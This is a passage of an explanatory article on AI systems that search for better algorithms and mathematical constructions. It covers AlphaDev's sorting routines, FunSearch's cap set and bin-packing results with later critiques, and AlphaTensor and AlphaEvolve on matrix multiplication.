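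A shorter program is not always faster. Mankowitz and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between length and running time for three-item networks, but almost none for VarSort4, and for VarSort5 the longer programs tended to be faster. When AlphaDev optimised VarSort4 for measured time, it beat the human version by about 5%. On a problem from a programming contest, AlphaDev's 29-instruction solution was faster than the human one, which had 13 instructions, because AlphaDev had replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

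### What made the library faster

AlphaDev's program for sorting three items used 17 instructions, against 18 in the human benchmark, and its program for five items used 42, against 46. For four items, it only matched the benchmark's 28. With a modified version of the system, DeepMind also saved three instructions for six items, two for seven and one for eight.

DeepMind's researchers translated the programs for three, four and five items into C++ and offered them to LLVM, an open-source collection of compilers and libraries. For five items they used a 43-instruction version because it led to more efficient C++ code. LLVM adopted the routines more than a year before DeepMind published its paper. Klauser (2022) recorded the change on 8 April 2022 in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*. When LLVM simplified its sorting code in August 2024, it kept the branchless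 routines.

Mankowitz and Michi reported that the library became up to 70% faster on short lists and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items. The larger figure is for five items. The smaller one comes from 32-bit whole numbers on an ARM processor, and the full results for lists of 262,144 items vary:

| Type of number | Intel | ARM | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit whole numbers | 1.0% less time | 1.7% less time | no clear change |
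| 64-bit whole numbers | 1.3% less time | 0.5% less time | 2.8% less time |
| Numbers with fractions | 1.2% more time | 1.6% less time | 0.8% less time |

Most of the gain on short lists came from removing branches, as the four-item routine shows. AlphaDev found nothing shorter than the ordinary sorting network for four items, yet the new routine took 64% less time than the library's old one on the Intel processor, so the shortcuts cannot explain the speedup. The library's old routines had branches and the new ones did not. Mankowitz and colleagues credit the gains to branchless code as well as to the swap move.

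Branchless sorting networks predate AlphaDev. In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015), Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues used them to sort the short lists inside quicksort, a standard method for long lists, and measured significant speed-ups. AlphaDev's work was still useful because it brought the technique into a library with millions of users.

The benefit also depends on the surrounding code. When Justine added the new routines to a simple sorting function on one Intel computer, its speed fell from 275 to 255 megabytes a second. This was a single informal test, and DeepMind's measurements are better evidence about LLVM's own function, but it shows that a good small routine can slow down a different program.

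### A rival that edits programs at random

DeepMind also tried a search that made random edits, such as changing an instruction or swapping two, and usually kept an edit if it made the program more correct or shorter. Starting from an empty program, this search never found one that sorted correctly. In the worst case it went through 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev went through 12 million. The difference in total computing was smaller than the difference in program counts, because a random edit takes much less computing than a step guided by a neural network.

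The random search did much better when DeepMind started it from a near-optimal program, matching AlphaDev's program lengths for three, four and five items in less time. Ullrich and Hack report that the random search took 0.4 seconds for three items, compared with six minutes for AlphaDev, and just under six hours for five items, compared with about 17 and a half hours. AlphaDev still did better on the routines with branches, where the random search could only optimise for length because timing a program after every edit would have taken too long.

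Programmers have known efficient sorting networks since the 1960s, so anyone looking for a shorter program would probably start from one. Deleting a single line from Justine's version of the three-item network produces the shortcut. It would have been harder to find from other versions, because it works only if the spare register still holds A. Ullrich and Hack also tried Stoke, an established program that makes random edits. Even when started from a correct sorting program, Stoke did not find a shortest one for three items.

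AlphaDev had no such starting point, so finding the shortcut says more about its search than the size of the saving would suggest.

### Is 17 the minimum?

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that no program for sorting three items is shorter than 17 instructions. They had spent more than three days searching roughly 10³² programs by brute force, using rules to skip most of them. Neri (2023) then presented two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*.

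One program has 14 instructions, some of which run more than once in a loop. The other has 15 instructions and no branches. It makes three comparisons and packs the results into a single number, using instructions that include the previous comparison's outcome when they add or subtract. It then looks up that number in a 24-entry table that gives each item's final position, so it never swaps items.

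Both programs use steps that were not available to AlphaDev in the three-item task, where it had only plain copies, comparisons and conditional moves. The loop needs jumps and repeated reads of one memory location, while the other program needs arithmetic and a table. Neri therefore refuted the claim as DeepMind had worded it, but not the narrower claim that 17 instructions is the minimum when using only the kinds AlphaDev had. The table-based program is further from a sorting network than anything AlphaDev found for three items.

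Neri also wrote a plain C++ version that two compilers turned into 18 instructions. AlphaDev's 17-instruction program took between 7% and 29% longer to run than this version on the two processors tested. Neri claims no originality for the C++ version, which other people had very likely written before.

### Every shortest program for three items

Ullrich and Hack confirmed the narrower claim by finding every shortest program. Their search records what each unfinished program does to all possible orderings of the input. If two unfinished programs leave the same register contents, the search continues with only one of them. It also drops any program that cannot finish within the remaining instructions.

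Ullrich and Hack count instructions from the point where the numbers are already in registers, so their minimum for three items is 11. Adding three loads and three stores gives AlphaDev's 17. Their search found 5,602 programs of 11 instructions, many of which differ only in the order of their instructions or the choice of registers. For four items, two weeks of computing showed that no program of 19 instructions works. The minimum is therefore 20, or 28 with loads and stores, and AlphaDev had failed to improve on the human program because no shorter one exists.

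| Items | Ullrich and Hack's fastest search | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.1 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Four | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Five | 11 minutes | about 17.5 hours |

Their search was about a hundred times faster than AlphaDev for five items and several thousand times faster for three. It ran on what they call a standard notebook, while AlphaDev used a large set of Google's specialised chips. But they took AlphaDev's times from DeepMind's paper because they could not run its code. Their fastest setting discards unpromising programs and can miss some of the shortest ones, so they did not use it for the proofs.

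Ullrich and Hack had two further advantages. They knew from AlphaDev what program lengths were possible, and they tailored their search to sorting, for example by favouring unfinished programs that had already reduced the number of different orderings. They presented the work in the distinguished papers session at the compiler conference CGO in March 2025. Their work shows that this problem did not require reinforcement learning, though people might not have looked for these programs without AlphaDev's example.

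Three-item sorting programs with the same number of instructions can differ widely in speed. In a test of the full set of more than 5,600 such programs, the fastest took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest took 10.9. AlphaDev's took 6.7 milliseconds and ranked 1,494th, while a handwritten version took 6.6.

Changing the instructions helped more than perfecting the search. Ullrich and Hack wrote an ordinary three-item sorting network with instructions that return the smaller or larger of two numbers. It took only 5.3 milliseconds, faster than every program in the space that AlphaDev had searched. The same was true of the best programs they had found for four and five items.

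### One rule behind the savings

Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2024), in *Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level*, found that each of AlphaDev's programs was an ordinary sorting network with some of the copies missing. A comparator doesn't need its copy if the spare register already holds the right number when no swap is needed, because the program overwrites that register when a swap is needed. This is the same argument as for the swap move, but it is not restricted to three items.

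They turned the rule into a procedure. For each comparator in a network, a logic solver checks whether the earlier comparisons guarantee that the register has the right contents. If they do, the procedure deletes the copy. For networks of two to eight items, the procedure saved as many instructions as AlphaDev in all but two cases. For seven items, it found a program of 74 instructions, two fewer than AlphaDev's. For five, its program had 43 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, because AlphaDev had also reused a register left over from loading a number, a saving the procedure did not check for.

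The researchers then applied the procedure to networks of up to 128 items, far more than AlphaDev could handle. The number of instructions saved grew roughly in line with the number of items, and the procedure removed at least 17 instructions from a network for 32 items. But the shorter programs need more registers, so the shortest is not always the best.

The figures for five items do not agree as neatly as those for three and four:

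| Items | Sorting network | AlphaDev | Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp | AlphaDev without loads and stores | Ullrich and Hack's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 18 | 17 | 17 | 11 | 11 |
| Four | 28 | 28 | 28 | 20 | 20 |
| Five | 46 | 42 | 43 | 32 | about 33, not proved |

Excluding its five loads and five stores, AlphaDev's 42-instruction program for sorting five items has 32 instructions, one fewer than Ullrich and Hack's approximate minimum of 33. Their figure matches the 43-instruction version that DeepMind used for the library, also without loads and stores. Ullrich and Hack left out conditional moves that act when two numbers are equal, which the 42-instruction program uses, so the two counts may come from slightly different search spaces. Nobody has proved the minimum for five items.

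The shortcut was new even to leading specialists, though it takes only a few lines to explain. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp had both worked on the 2015 study of branchless sorting networks, so they had spent years on almost exactly this kind of code. They still describe AlphaDev's programs as better than any previously known, and as the starting point for their own work. Once they understood why the shortcut worked, they took it further than AlphaDev had.

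### Sorting is unusually easy to check

AlphaDev's evaluator ran each candidate program for sorting three, four or five items on every possible ordering of its inputs. Counting ties, there are 13 orderings of three items, 75 of four and 541 of five. For eight items there are 545,835, which would have made the test too slow to repeat throughout training.

Ordinary sorting networks offer a way round this. If a network sorts every list of zeros and ones, it sorts every list of numbers, so 256 tests are enough for eight items. But this does not hold for every program AlphaDev could write. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts every list of four zeros and ones but fails on (4, 3, 2, 1). A search that tested only zeros and ones would have accepted it as a new record, two instructions below the true minimum. DeepMind therefore restricted the conditional moves in its larger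 searches to make the short test reliable, and accepted that this might exclude some better programs.

No such test was available for VarInt, another routine that AlphaDev rewrote. VarInt decodes whole numbers that Google's Protocol Buffers format stores in a varying number of bytes. Each byte holds seven binary digits of the number and an extra digit that shows whether another byte follows. The number 300, for example, takes two bytes, 172 and 2. The decoder removes the extra digit from the first byte by subtracting 128, which leaves 44, and then adds 2 × 128 to get 300. Programs usually need one instruction to test the extra digit and another to remove it. AlphaDev found a single instruction that does both by adding a negative number, and its routine was about three times as fast as the human one.

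AlphaDev's designers checked this decoding routine on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. Unlike a sorting program, a decoder does arithmetic on the values, so it can be right on all 80 inputs and wrong on another. The three-fold speed-up holds for the inputs they measured, but the test is much weaker evidence that the routine is correct.

Hash functions, which turn data into short codes that a computer can use to find the data again, are even harder to check because no single code is correct. Designers instead measure how often different pieces of data receive the same code. Mankowitz and Michi report that AlphaDev made one hash function 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes, and Google released it in Abseil, its open-source C++ library.

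## What did FunSearch add to mathematics, and how?

In 2023 FunSearch found a set of 512 points that is still the largest known solution to the cap set problem in eight dimensions. It also improved a related growth bound by more than anyone had in 20 years. Both improvements were numerically small. But FunSearch returns its answers as short programs, and its designers noticed a symmetry in one program and used it to find much larger structures. FunSearch's rules for packing items into bins beat the standard methods in DeepMind's tests, though an older, simpler rule does better across a wide range of data.

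### The cap set problem

The problem concerns points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2. In two dimensions, the nine such points make a three-by-three grid. Three points form a line if, in each coordinate, they either all agree or all differ. So (0,0), (0,1) and (0,2) form a line, and so do (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0), because lines can wrap around the edges of the grid. Equivalently, three points form a line if the sum of their values in each coordinate is a multiple of 3. A *cap set* is a set of points that contains no line. The card game Set uses the four-dimensional version.

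In two dimensions the largest cap set has four points, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Five is impossible. Each row is a line, so it can hold at most two of the points, and the three rows would have to hold two, two and one. Four lines pass through the point that is alone in its row. One of them is that row, so the other four points must lie on the remaining three lines. At least two of those points then share a line with the first point, which makes three in a line.

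Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. The eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate the size of the search space at about 3¹⁶⁰⁰.

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the maximum size of a cap set grows with the number of dimensions. Pairing every point of one cap set with every point of another gives a cap set in the combined dimensions, so the 112-point set in six dimensions gives a set of 112 × 112 points in twelve dimensions. Repeating this shows that the maximum grows by a factor of at least 112^(1/6), or about 2.196, per dimension. In 2017 Jordan Ellenberg, who later worked on FunSearch, and Dion Gijswijt proved that the factor is at most 2.756.

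### One function inside a human-written program

In the cap set program, the language model writes only the function that gives each point a priority. The human-written part, called the skeleton, repeatedly adds the point with the highest priority to the set and removes from consideration any point that would complete a line with two points already in the set. When no points remain, the evaluator counts the points in the set. Because the skeleton rules out every point that would complete a line, even a bad priority function produces a valid set, though it may be small.

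The first version of the function gives every point a priority of 0, and the skeleton breaks ties by taking points in numerical order. In two dimensions, the skeleton takes (0,0) and (0,1), rules out (0,2), then takes (1,0) and (1,1), which rules out all the remaining points. In any number of dimensions, this version produces every point with no 2 among its coordinates. In eight dimensions there are 256 such points, half as many as FunSearch eventually found.

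The search then repeats these steps:

1. The system picks one of ten "islands", which are separate populations of programs, and draws two programs from it, favouring those that score well and are short.
2. It shows the language model both versions of the function, the worse one first, followed by the heading of a third version with nothing under it.
3. The model writes the third version. It makes four attempts for each prompt.
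4. The evaluator runs each attempt inside the skeleton and discards any that crashes, takes longer than 30 seconds or needs more than two gigabytes of memory.
5. The programs that pass go into the same island, along with their scores.

FunSearch keeps its programs in separate groups, called islands, so that one fairly good approach doesn't take over the whole population early. Every four hours it empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. The model writes millions of programs, so the designers chose a fast model, Google's Codey, over slower ones that wrote better code.

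### Why search for programs?

DeepMind first tried the more obvious approach of searching for the points directly, using reinforcement learning, but this "didn't scale in particular to large problem sizes", as Alhussein Fawzi of the FunSearch team told the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Davis published the reply in his critical review, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024).

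Large solutions to the kind of problem FunSearch worked on tend to have a pattern, which a short program can generate. One structure that FunSearch found has 237,984 members, but the function that generates it is under 20 lines long. Changing one line of the function can rearrange the whole structure in an orderly way. Making the same change to a list of the members would take thousands of coordinated edits.

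Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that FunSearch succeeds because it favours solutions with short descriptions. Davis objects that brevity can't be the whole explanation. A program of about 40 lines could try every possible set and return the true maximum in any dimension, but it would never finish. FunSearch's time limit excludes such a program, so the search favours patterns that are short to write and quick to compute.

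### 512 points in eight dimensions

The previous record in eight dimensions was 496 points, from a complicated combination of smaller cap sets. FunSearch's skeleton contained no method for combining cap sets. Only four of the 140 runs reached 512 points. In nine dimensions, FunSearch matched the existing record of 1,082.

The team noticed a pattern in the order in which the program had chosen the 512 points. The first 128 had no zeros, the next 256 had four nonzero coordinates, and the last 128 had five. There are 256 points without zeros, so the set contained exactly half of them. To find out which half, the team looked at the code, where a point's priority depended on whether certain pairs of its coordinates matched, such as the second and the last. They found that a point without zeros belonged to the set when at least two of three such pairs matched. They worked out similar rules for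 the other points and wrote a recipe that produces the set without a search. They also saw that the set resembled the Hill cap, the 112-point set in six dimensions, and suggested looking for similar constructions in higher dimensions.

Holden (2026), in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$*, built FunSearch's 512-point cap set, in different coordinates, from the Hill cap. The method starts from a cap set that stays the same when 1s and 2s trade places in two chosen coordinates, and replaces those two coordinates with four new ones. Each point with zeros in both chosen coordinates becomes eight points, and every other point becomes four. The Hill cap has 16 points of the first kind and 96 others, which gives 16 × 8 + 96 × 4 = 512.

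A known cap set in seven dimensions has 236 points, of which 40 have the two zeros. The same method turns it into a nine-dimensional set of 40 × 8 + 196 × 4 = 1,104 points, beating the previous record of 1,082. Two of the new set's three layers are FunSearch's set. Holden explored the problem with help from GPT-6 Astra, a much newer language model.

FunSearch's set therefore belongs to a pattern that extends to other dimensions. Holden's derivation also shows that mathematicians could have built the set from a cap set they already had, although nobody did before FunSearch.

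### A symmetry that people found in the code

The 512-point set did not improve the growth bound, because its growth factor per dimension, 512^(1/8) or about 2.181, is lower than the Hill cap's 2.196. The best bounds at the time came from *admissible sets*, which specify how to combine small cap sets into very large ones.

An admissible set is a collection of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s. All the strings have the same length and the same number of nonzero entries, but no two have their nonzero entries in exactly the same positions. For any three strings, there must also be a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or two 0s and one nonzero digit. The strings 012, 201 and 120 satisfy this because their first entries are 0, 2 and 1. The set is also full-size, because it uses all three ways to choose two positions out of three.

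FunSearch found a full-size set of 792 strings of length 12, which raised the lower bound on the growth factor from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The team then read the function that produced the set. It used only the remainder of each position's number after division by 4, so it treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. It compared entries only within a group. Rotating the three entries of any group therefore left a string's priority unchanged.

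To make the pattern easier to see, the team ran FunSearch again with a small penalty for functions that gave high priority to strings the skeleton then had to reject. They also checked that the set itself was symmetric. The function's symmetry did not guarantee this, because the skeleton could have rejected one string and kept its rotated copy.

The three-string example has the same symmetry, since rotating 012 gives 201, then 120, then 012 again. Most admissible sets don't. For example, swapping 1 and 2 in the first position of each string gives 012, 101 and 220, which is still admissible but no longer symmetric, because it lacks 201. Fewer than 1% of the full-size sets of length 12 are symmetric, yet three of the five runs succeeded and all three produced a symmetric set.

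The team rewrote the skeleton to build only symmetric sets. It worked with groups of three entries, and each group could take one of seven basic forms. For strings of length 24, this reduced the candidates from 282 billion strings to fewer than six million patterns, before filtering by the number of nonzero entries. FunSearch then found a full-size set of 3,003 strings of length 15, which gave a bound of 2.2194. At length 24 it found 237,984 of a possible 346,104 strings, which raised the bound to 2.2202. In a thousand dimensions, a growth factor of 2.2202 gives between two and three times as many points as 2.2180.

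For comparison, the team ran 1,024 copies of a conventional solver for at least 50 hours each. The solver searches for values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. On its own, it found a full-size set of length 9 but none of length 10. With constraints a mathematician devised by hand, it reached length 11. FunSearch reached length 12 without help and length 15 with the symmetry.

This symmetry is the best evidence that FunSearch produced a discovery people could use. Researchers could state it without mentioning the program, check it, and apply it to cases FunSearch had not yet tried. When they used it to narrow the search further, the results improved.

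### Which parts of the system mattered?

DeepMind removed or replaced parts of FunSearch and ran each version five times on the search for all 3,003 strings of length 15:

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in the prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| The same starting prompt every time, so no evolution | 0 of 5 |
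| No skeleton for the priority function | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder, an open-source language model, instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

With five runs of each version, chance could explain the difference between two successes and none. The average size of the sets is more informative, and it fell most without the skeleton or without evolution. The version without a skeleton had to produce the whole ordered list of strings, though a human-written routine still went through the list and rejected invalid strings.

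The choice of language model mattered less. With StarCoder, FunSearch never completed the set, but it still found sets large enough to beat the earlier growth bound. Random edits did worse, and their best run was at least 240 strings short after more than 50 million programs. The designers had also tuned these edits by hand so that they could produce some of FunSearch's best programs, and repeatedly had to add missing operations.

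The model's clearest advantage over random edits was speed. According to figures Davis obtained, FunSearch's best run began 1,161 strings short of the full set. It was 468 short after 840 programs and 75 short after 88,548, and it reached the full set after about 1.7 million. Random edits took more than a million programs to get within 800 strings of it.

Davis was surprised that the team had chosen such a simple skeleton, which sets every priority at the start and doesn't change them as it chooses points. Davis suggested that a more sophisticated search might do better. Romera-Paredes and colleagues were surprised that such a simple method gave good cap sets. They had tried functions that took the chosen points into account, and these did no better.

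FunSearch's reliability varied greatly between problems. Very few runs found the 512-point set, but all 15 runs on admissible sets, across three sizes, improved the growth bound. The team estimated that a two-million-program experiment would cost $800 to $1,400 in rented computing.

FunSearch also improved results on two other mathematical problems. In the first, messages use an alphabet of 11 symbols arranged in a ring, and a receiver may confuse neighbouring symbols. FunSearch found 754 four-symbol messages that a receiver could not confuse with one another, six more than the previous record. The second, the corners problem, is to find large sets that avoid a particular three-point shape. FunSearch improved two bounds on how fast such sets can grow.

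### Packing bins

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next one arrives. The goal is to use as few bins as possible. "First fit" puts each item in the first bin with room for it, and "best fit" puts it in the bin where the least space would remain. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that scores the available bins.

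The next table shows how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum. The OR collections are standard test problems. In the Weibull problems, item sizes come from a distribution similar to those in many real scheduling tasks.

| | OR1 | OR4 | Weibull, 5,000 items | Weibull, 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 6.42% | 5.23% | 4.23% | 4.00% |
| Best fit | 5.81% | 4.94% | 3.98% | 3.79% |
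| FunSearch | 5.30% | 2.47% | 0.68% | 0.03% |

DeepMind evolved separate rules for the two kinds of problem. In ten runs on the Weibull problems, FunSearch beat both standard rules every time.

In the OR problems, bins hold 150 units and items measure between 20 and 100. Suppose an item of size 60 arrives when one bin has 70 units free and another has 100. Best fit puts it in the first bin, leaving a gap of 10, which is too small for any later item. FunSearch's rule puts it in the second, leaving 40. The rule uses the bin with the least free space only if the item would almost fill it, and otherwise leaves enough room for another item.

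In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested how well such rules work on other problems. They compared five rules from language models, three of them FunSearch's, with five human-designed rules on 6,064 problems from 12 collections. Best fit came first overall, and FunSearch's best OR rule came second. FunSearch's Weibull rule came last on every collection, including one drawn from a different Weibull distribution. On average it used 113% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with about 6% for best fit. Adjusting the numbers in the evolved rules barely helped.

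Sim and colleagues also confirmed DeepMind's original finding. On problems like those it had evolved on, with 10,000 items, the Weibull rule used only 0.37% more bins than the minimum, while best fit used 4% more. The evaluator had rewarded performance on one kind of data, and FunSearch found a rule that exploited that data's features. The rule is useful when items always follow the same distribution, but it is not a general replacement for best fit.

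Later developers kept using the same narrow test. In *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024), Liu and colleagues evolved their own packing rules on FunSearch's five Weibull training problems.

In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) examined why the evolved rules worked. FunSearch's OR rule was fairly easy to follow because it is a list of conditions, about half of which never affect the outcome. The Weibull rule is only a few lines long, but one line subtracts each bin's score from that of the next bin in the list, and they could not tell from the code what this achieved. They had to watch the rule pack items, as they would have with a neural network. They found that it avoids leaving gaps smaller than about 20 units, a threshold that does not appear in the code, unless the item fills the bin exactly.

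Both rules therefore rest on one idea, which Herrmann and Pallez reduced to a simple rule with two thresholds. If placing an item would leave a gap no larger than the first threshold in any bin, the rule picks the tightest such bin. Otherwise, it uses only bins where the gap would exceed the second threshold, or opens a new one. With thresholds chosen for each distribution, this rule outperformed FunSearch's by 0.71% on the OR-type problems and 0.12% on the Weibull ones. Finding good thresholds took minutes on a laptop.

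Herrmann and Pallez conclude that FunSearch made no mathematical discovery in bin packing. They found no earlier research on these distributions, so best fit was a weak baseline. They acknowledge that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them, and that their own work followed the process DeepMind had proposed, in which people study a program's output and refine it. But they learned from the rule's behaviour, whereas the symmetry in the admissible sets was visible in the code.

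### How much did the language model contribute?

Davis's main complaint was about publicity. *MIT Technology Review* reported that DeepMind had used a language model to "crack a famous unsolved problem", and a headline in *Nature* said the system had outdone human mathematicians. FunSearch had improved some bounds, but the cap set problem remained unsolved. Romera-Paredes and colleagues quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who once called it perhaps his favourite open question. Davis points out that Tao mainly wanted to know whether cap sets can fill a fixed share of the space in high dimensions, and that Ellenberg and Gijswijt settled this in 2017.

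Davis also argues that the model showed very little understanding of mathematics. It saw two functions and wrote a third, without being asked to solve anything. Even a model with superhuman mathematical ability would have had no opportunity to use that ability. Davis overstates slightly when he writes that the model never learned what the problem was, since the skeleton's comments mention cap sets and remain in the prompt. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues largely agree with his underlying point. They believe the model made little use of the context, though its training on human programs led it to write code resembling what people write.

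Davis considers the use of the symmetry the most interesting part of the project and gives Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit for it, which seems too high. Fewer than 1% of the full-size sets of length 12 are symmetric, so a mathematician who examined a typical one would have seen no symmetry. FunSearch found symmetric examples and expressed them in code that showed the pattern. People recognised what it meant, checked it and redesigned the search. They had also chosen the problem, the skeleton and the score.

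Davis also asked which other problems the team had tried without success. The *Nature* article does not answer this, but it says FunSearch works best when a program can quickly score each answer, the score rewards partial progress, and people can isolate one function to improve. Proving theorems did not meet these conditions because the team saw no good way to score a partial proof.

FunSearch has been more influential than Davis expected. He thought it would be one of the least promising ways to apply AI to mathematics. Other researchers have since extended it, and DeepMind built a successor called AlphaEvolve. Herrmann and Pallez counted 1,498 citations by June 2026. Citations measure attention, however, and among the papers that cited FunSearch for bin packing, they found none that built on the evolved rules.

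### The bounds in 2026

FunSearch's record in eight dimensions still stood in November 2026, but Holden had improved those in nine and eleven:

| Dimensions | Largest known before FunSearch | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 236 | 236 |
| 8 | 496 | 512 |
| 9 | 1,082 | 1,104 |
| 10 | 2,432 | 2,432 |
| 11 | 5,504 | 5,744 |

Holden's record in eleven dimensions came from a different construction, which replaces each point of the Hill cap with either 80 or 32 new ones. An earlier version used 80 for a slice of 40 points. Holden found a slice of 45, which added 5 × (80 − 32) = 240 points.

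The true maximums could be much larger. *The Endless Exam* (2026), which uses cap sets to test current AI models, lists proven upper limits of 5,619 points in ten dimensions and 16,857 in eleven.

Progress on the growth factor was slow before FunSearch. Yves Edel had established a lower bound of 2.2173 (Kovács, 2026, *A superlinear improvement on line-free sets in $\mathbb{F}_p^3$*), and Fred Tyrrell later raised it to 2.218 with the help of a logic solver. After FunSearch reached 2.2202, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *X-evolve*, used another search based on language models to find an admissible set of 1,270,863 strings of length 27, which raised the bound only to 2.2203. They noted that the gains were shrinking, from 0.0006 between lengths 15 and 21 to 0.0002 at length 24 and 0.0001 at length 27.

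*Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (Hametner and Tyrrell, 2026) proved that the bound obtained by multiplying copies of any one cap set can always be improved, but its method would change the record only in the 452nd decimal place.

In *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, Lu (2026) proved that the growth factor is greater than 2.2292. The previous best lower bound, announced by the mathematician Eric Naslund, was 2.22175. This increase was more than three times as large as FunSearch's, and it came from a different kind of construction. FunSearch and Zhai and colleagues had searched within constructions based on admissible sets, which require every small building block to be free of lines. Lu allowed lines in the blocks and arranged the rest of the construction so that none survived in the finished set. The best upper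 bound is still about 2.755.

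## Must the searcher be narrow, or only the test its results must pass?

So far, the evidence suggests that only the test has to be narrow. AlphaZero and AlphaDev had a narrow generator as well as a narrow test, but FunSearch used a language model to generate candidates for its strict evaluator. In autumn 2026, general AI models with much broader training proved theorems that experts had expected to be false, and a program called Lean checked the proofs.

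Lean is a language for writing out a theorem and every step of its proof. A small program at its core accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it. The test is as strict as the rules of chess, but it applies to a far larger range of questions.

Researchers have tried all three arrangements on matrix multiplication, so it allows a fairly direct comparison.

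### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Suppose the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h). Their product has the rows (ae + bg, af + bh) and (ce + dg, cf + dh), which takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

- m₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- m₂ = (c + d)e
- m₃ = a(f − h)
- m₄ = d(g − e)
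- m₅ = (a + b)h
- m₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- m₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The rows of the product are then (m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, m₃ + m₅) and (m₂ + m₄, m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆). For example, m₃ + m₅ is af − ah + ah + bh, which simplifies to af + bh.

The extra additions mean this isn't worthwhile for single numbers. But the letters can also stand for blocks of a larger matrix, and multiplying two large blocks takes much more work than adding them. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using the method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Repeating it on larger matrices reduces the number of operations for size n from about n³ to about n^2.81. The product of two blocks depends on their order, so this works only because the formulas never swap two factors.

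### A game player, a code writer and a random walk

In 2022 Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind presented AlphaTensor in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*. AlphaTensor is a version of AlphaZero that plays a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional table that records which products each output still needs. Each move multiplies a weighted sum of entries from one matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the other, using one multiplication. AlphaTensor chooses both sums and the outputs that will receive the product, and the game subtracts the product's contribution from the table. When only zeros remain, the moves form a correct method for multiplying the matrices.

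For 4×4 matrices, each AlphaTensor move consists of 48 weights. In ordinary arithmetic, each weight could be any whole number from −2 to 2, which gives 5⁴⁸, or about 3.6 × 10³³, combinations.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but it is valid only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor matched Strassen's 49. For some other sizes in ordinary arithmetic, it used fewer multiplications than earlier methods, such as 76 instead of 80 for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 one.

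AlphaTensor also reduced the number of multiplications for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer transformed its method into one with 95. They then developed a search that uses no neural network. It finds two multiplications that share a factor, such as *ab* and *ab′*, and replaces them with *a*(*b* + *b′*) and *ab′*, adjusting the outputs to match. Each replacement keeps the method correct and the number of multiplications the same. After many random replacements, two multiplications sometimes become similar enough to merge. In 2025 Moosbauer and Michael Poole limited this random walk to symmetric methods and reached 93 multiplications for 5×5 matrices, in any number system that allows division.

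AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025 as FunSearch's successor, searched less directly. Its language models rewrote the code of a numerical optimiser, which then looked for ways to multiply matrices. The optimiser found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers (which include the square root of −1) using 48 multiplications. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists complex matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's main improvements.

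Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon converted AlphaEvolve's method into one that needs no complex numbers. Their version works in any number system that allows division by 2, which excludes arithmetic modulo 2.

| Size | Method | Multiplications | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | Strassen's, used twice | 49 | Any number system |
| 4×4 | AlphaTensor | 47 | Modulo 2 |
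| 4×4 | AlphaEvolve | 48 | Complex numbers |
| 4×4 | Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic | 48 | Wherever division by 2 is possible |
| 5×5 | AlphaTensor | 96 | Modulo 2 |
| 5×5 | Kauers and Moosbauer | 95 | Modulo 2 |
| 5×5 | Moosbauer and Poole | 93 | Any system with division |

A method Abraham Waksman published in 1970 needs only 46 multiplications for 4×4 matrices. But it assumes that *xy* equals *yx*, so it doesn't work on blocks.

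On small matrices, a broadly trained generator had no clear advantage. AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve hold their 4×4 records in different number systems, and a random walk with one rewriting rule beat AlphaTensor on 5×5. All these searches could check their results exactly, and in the same way, by multiplying out the formulas and comparing them with the true product.

### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

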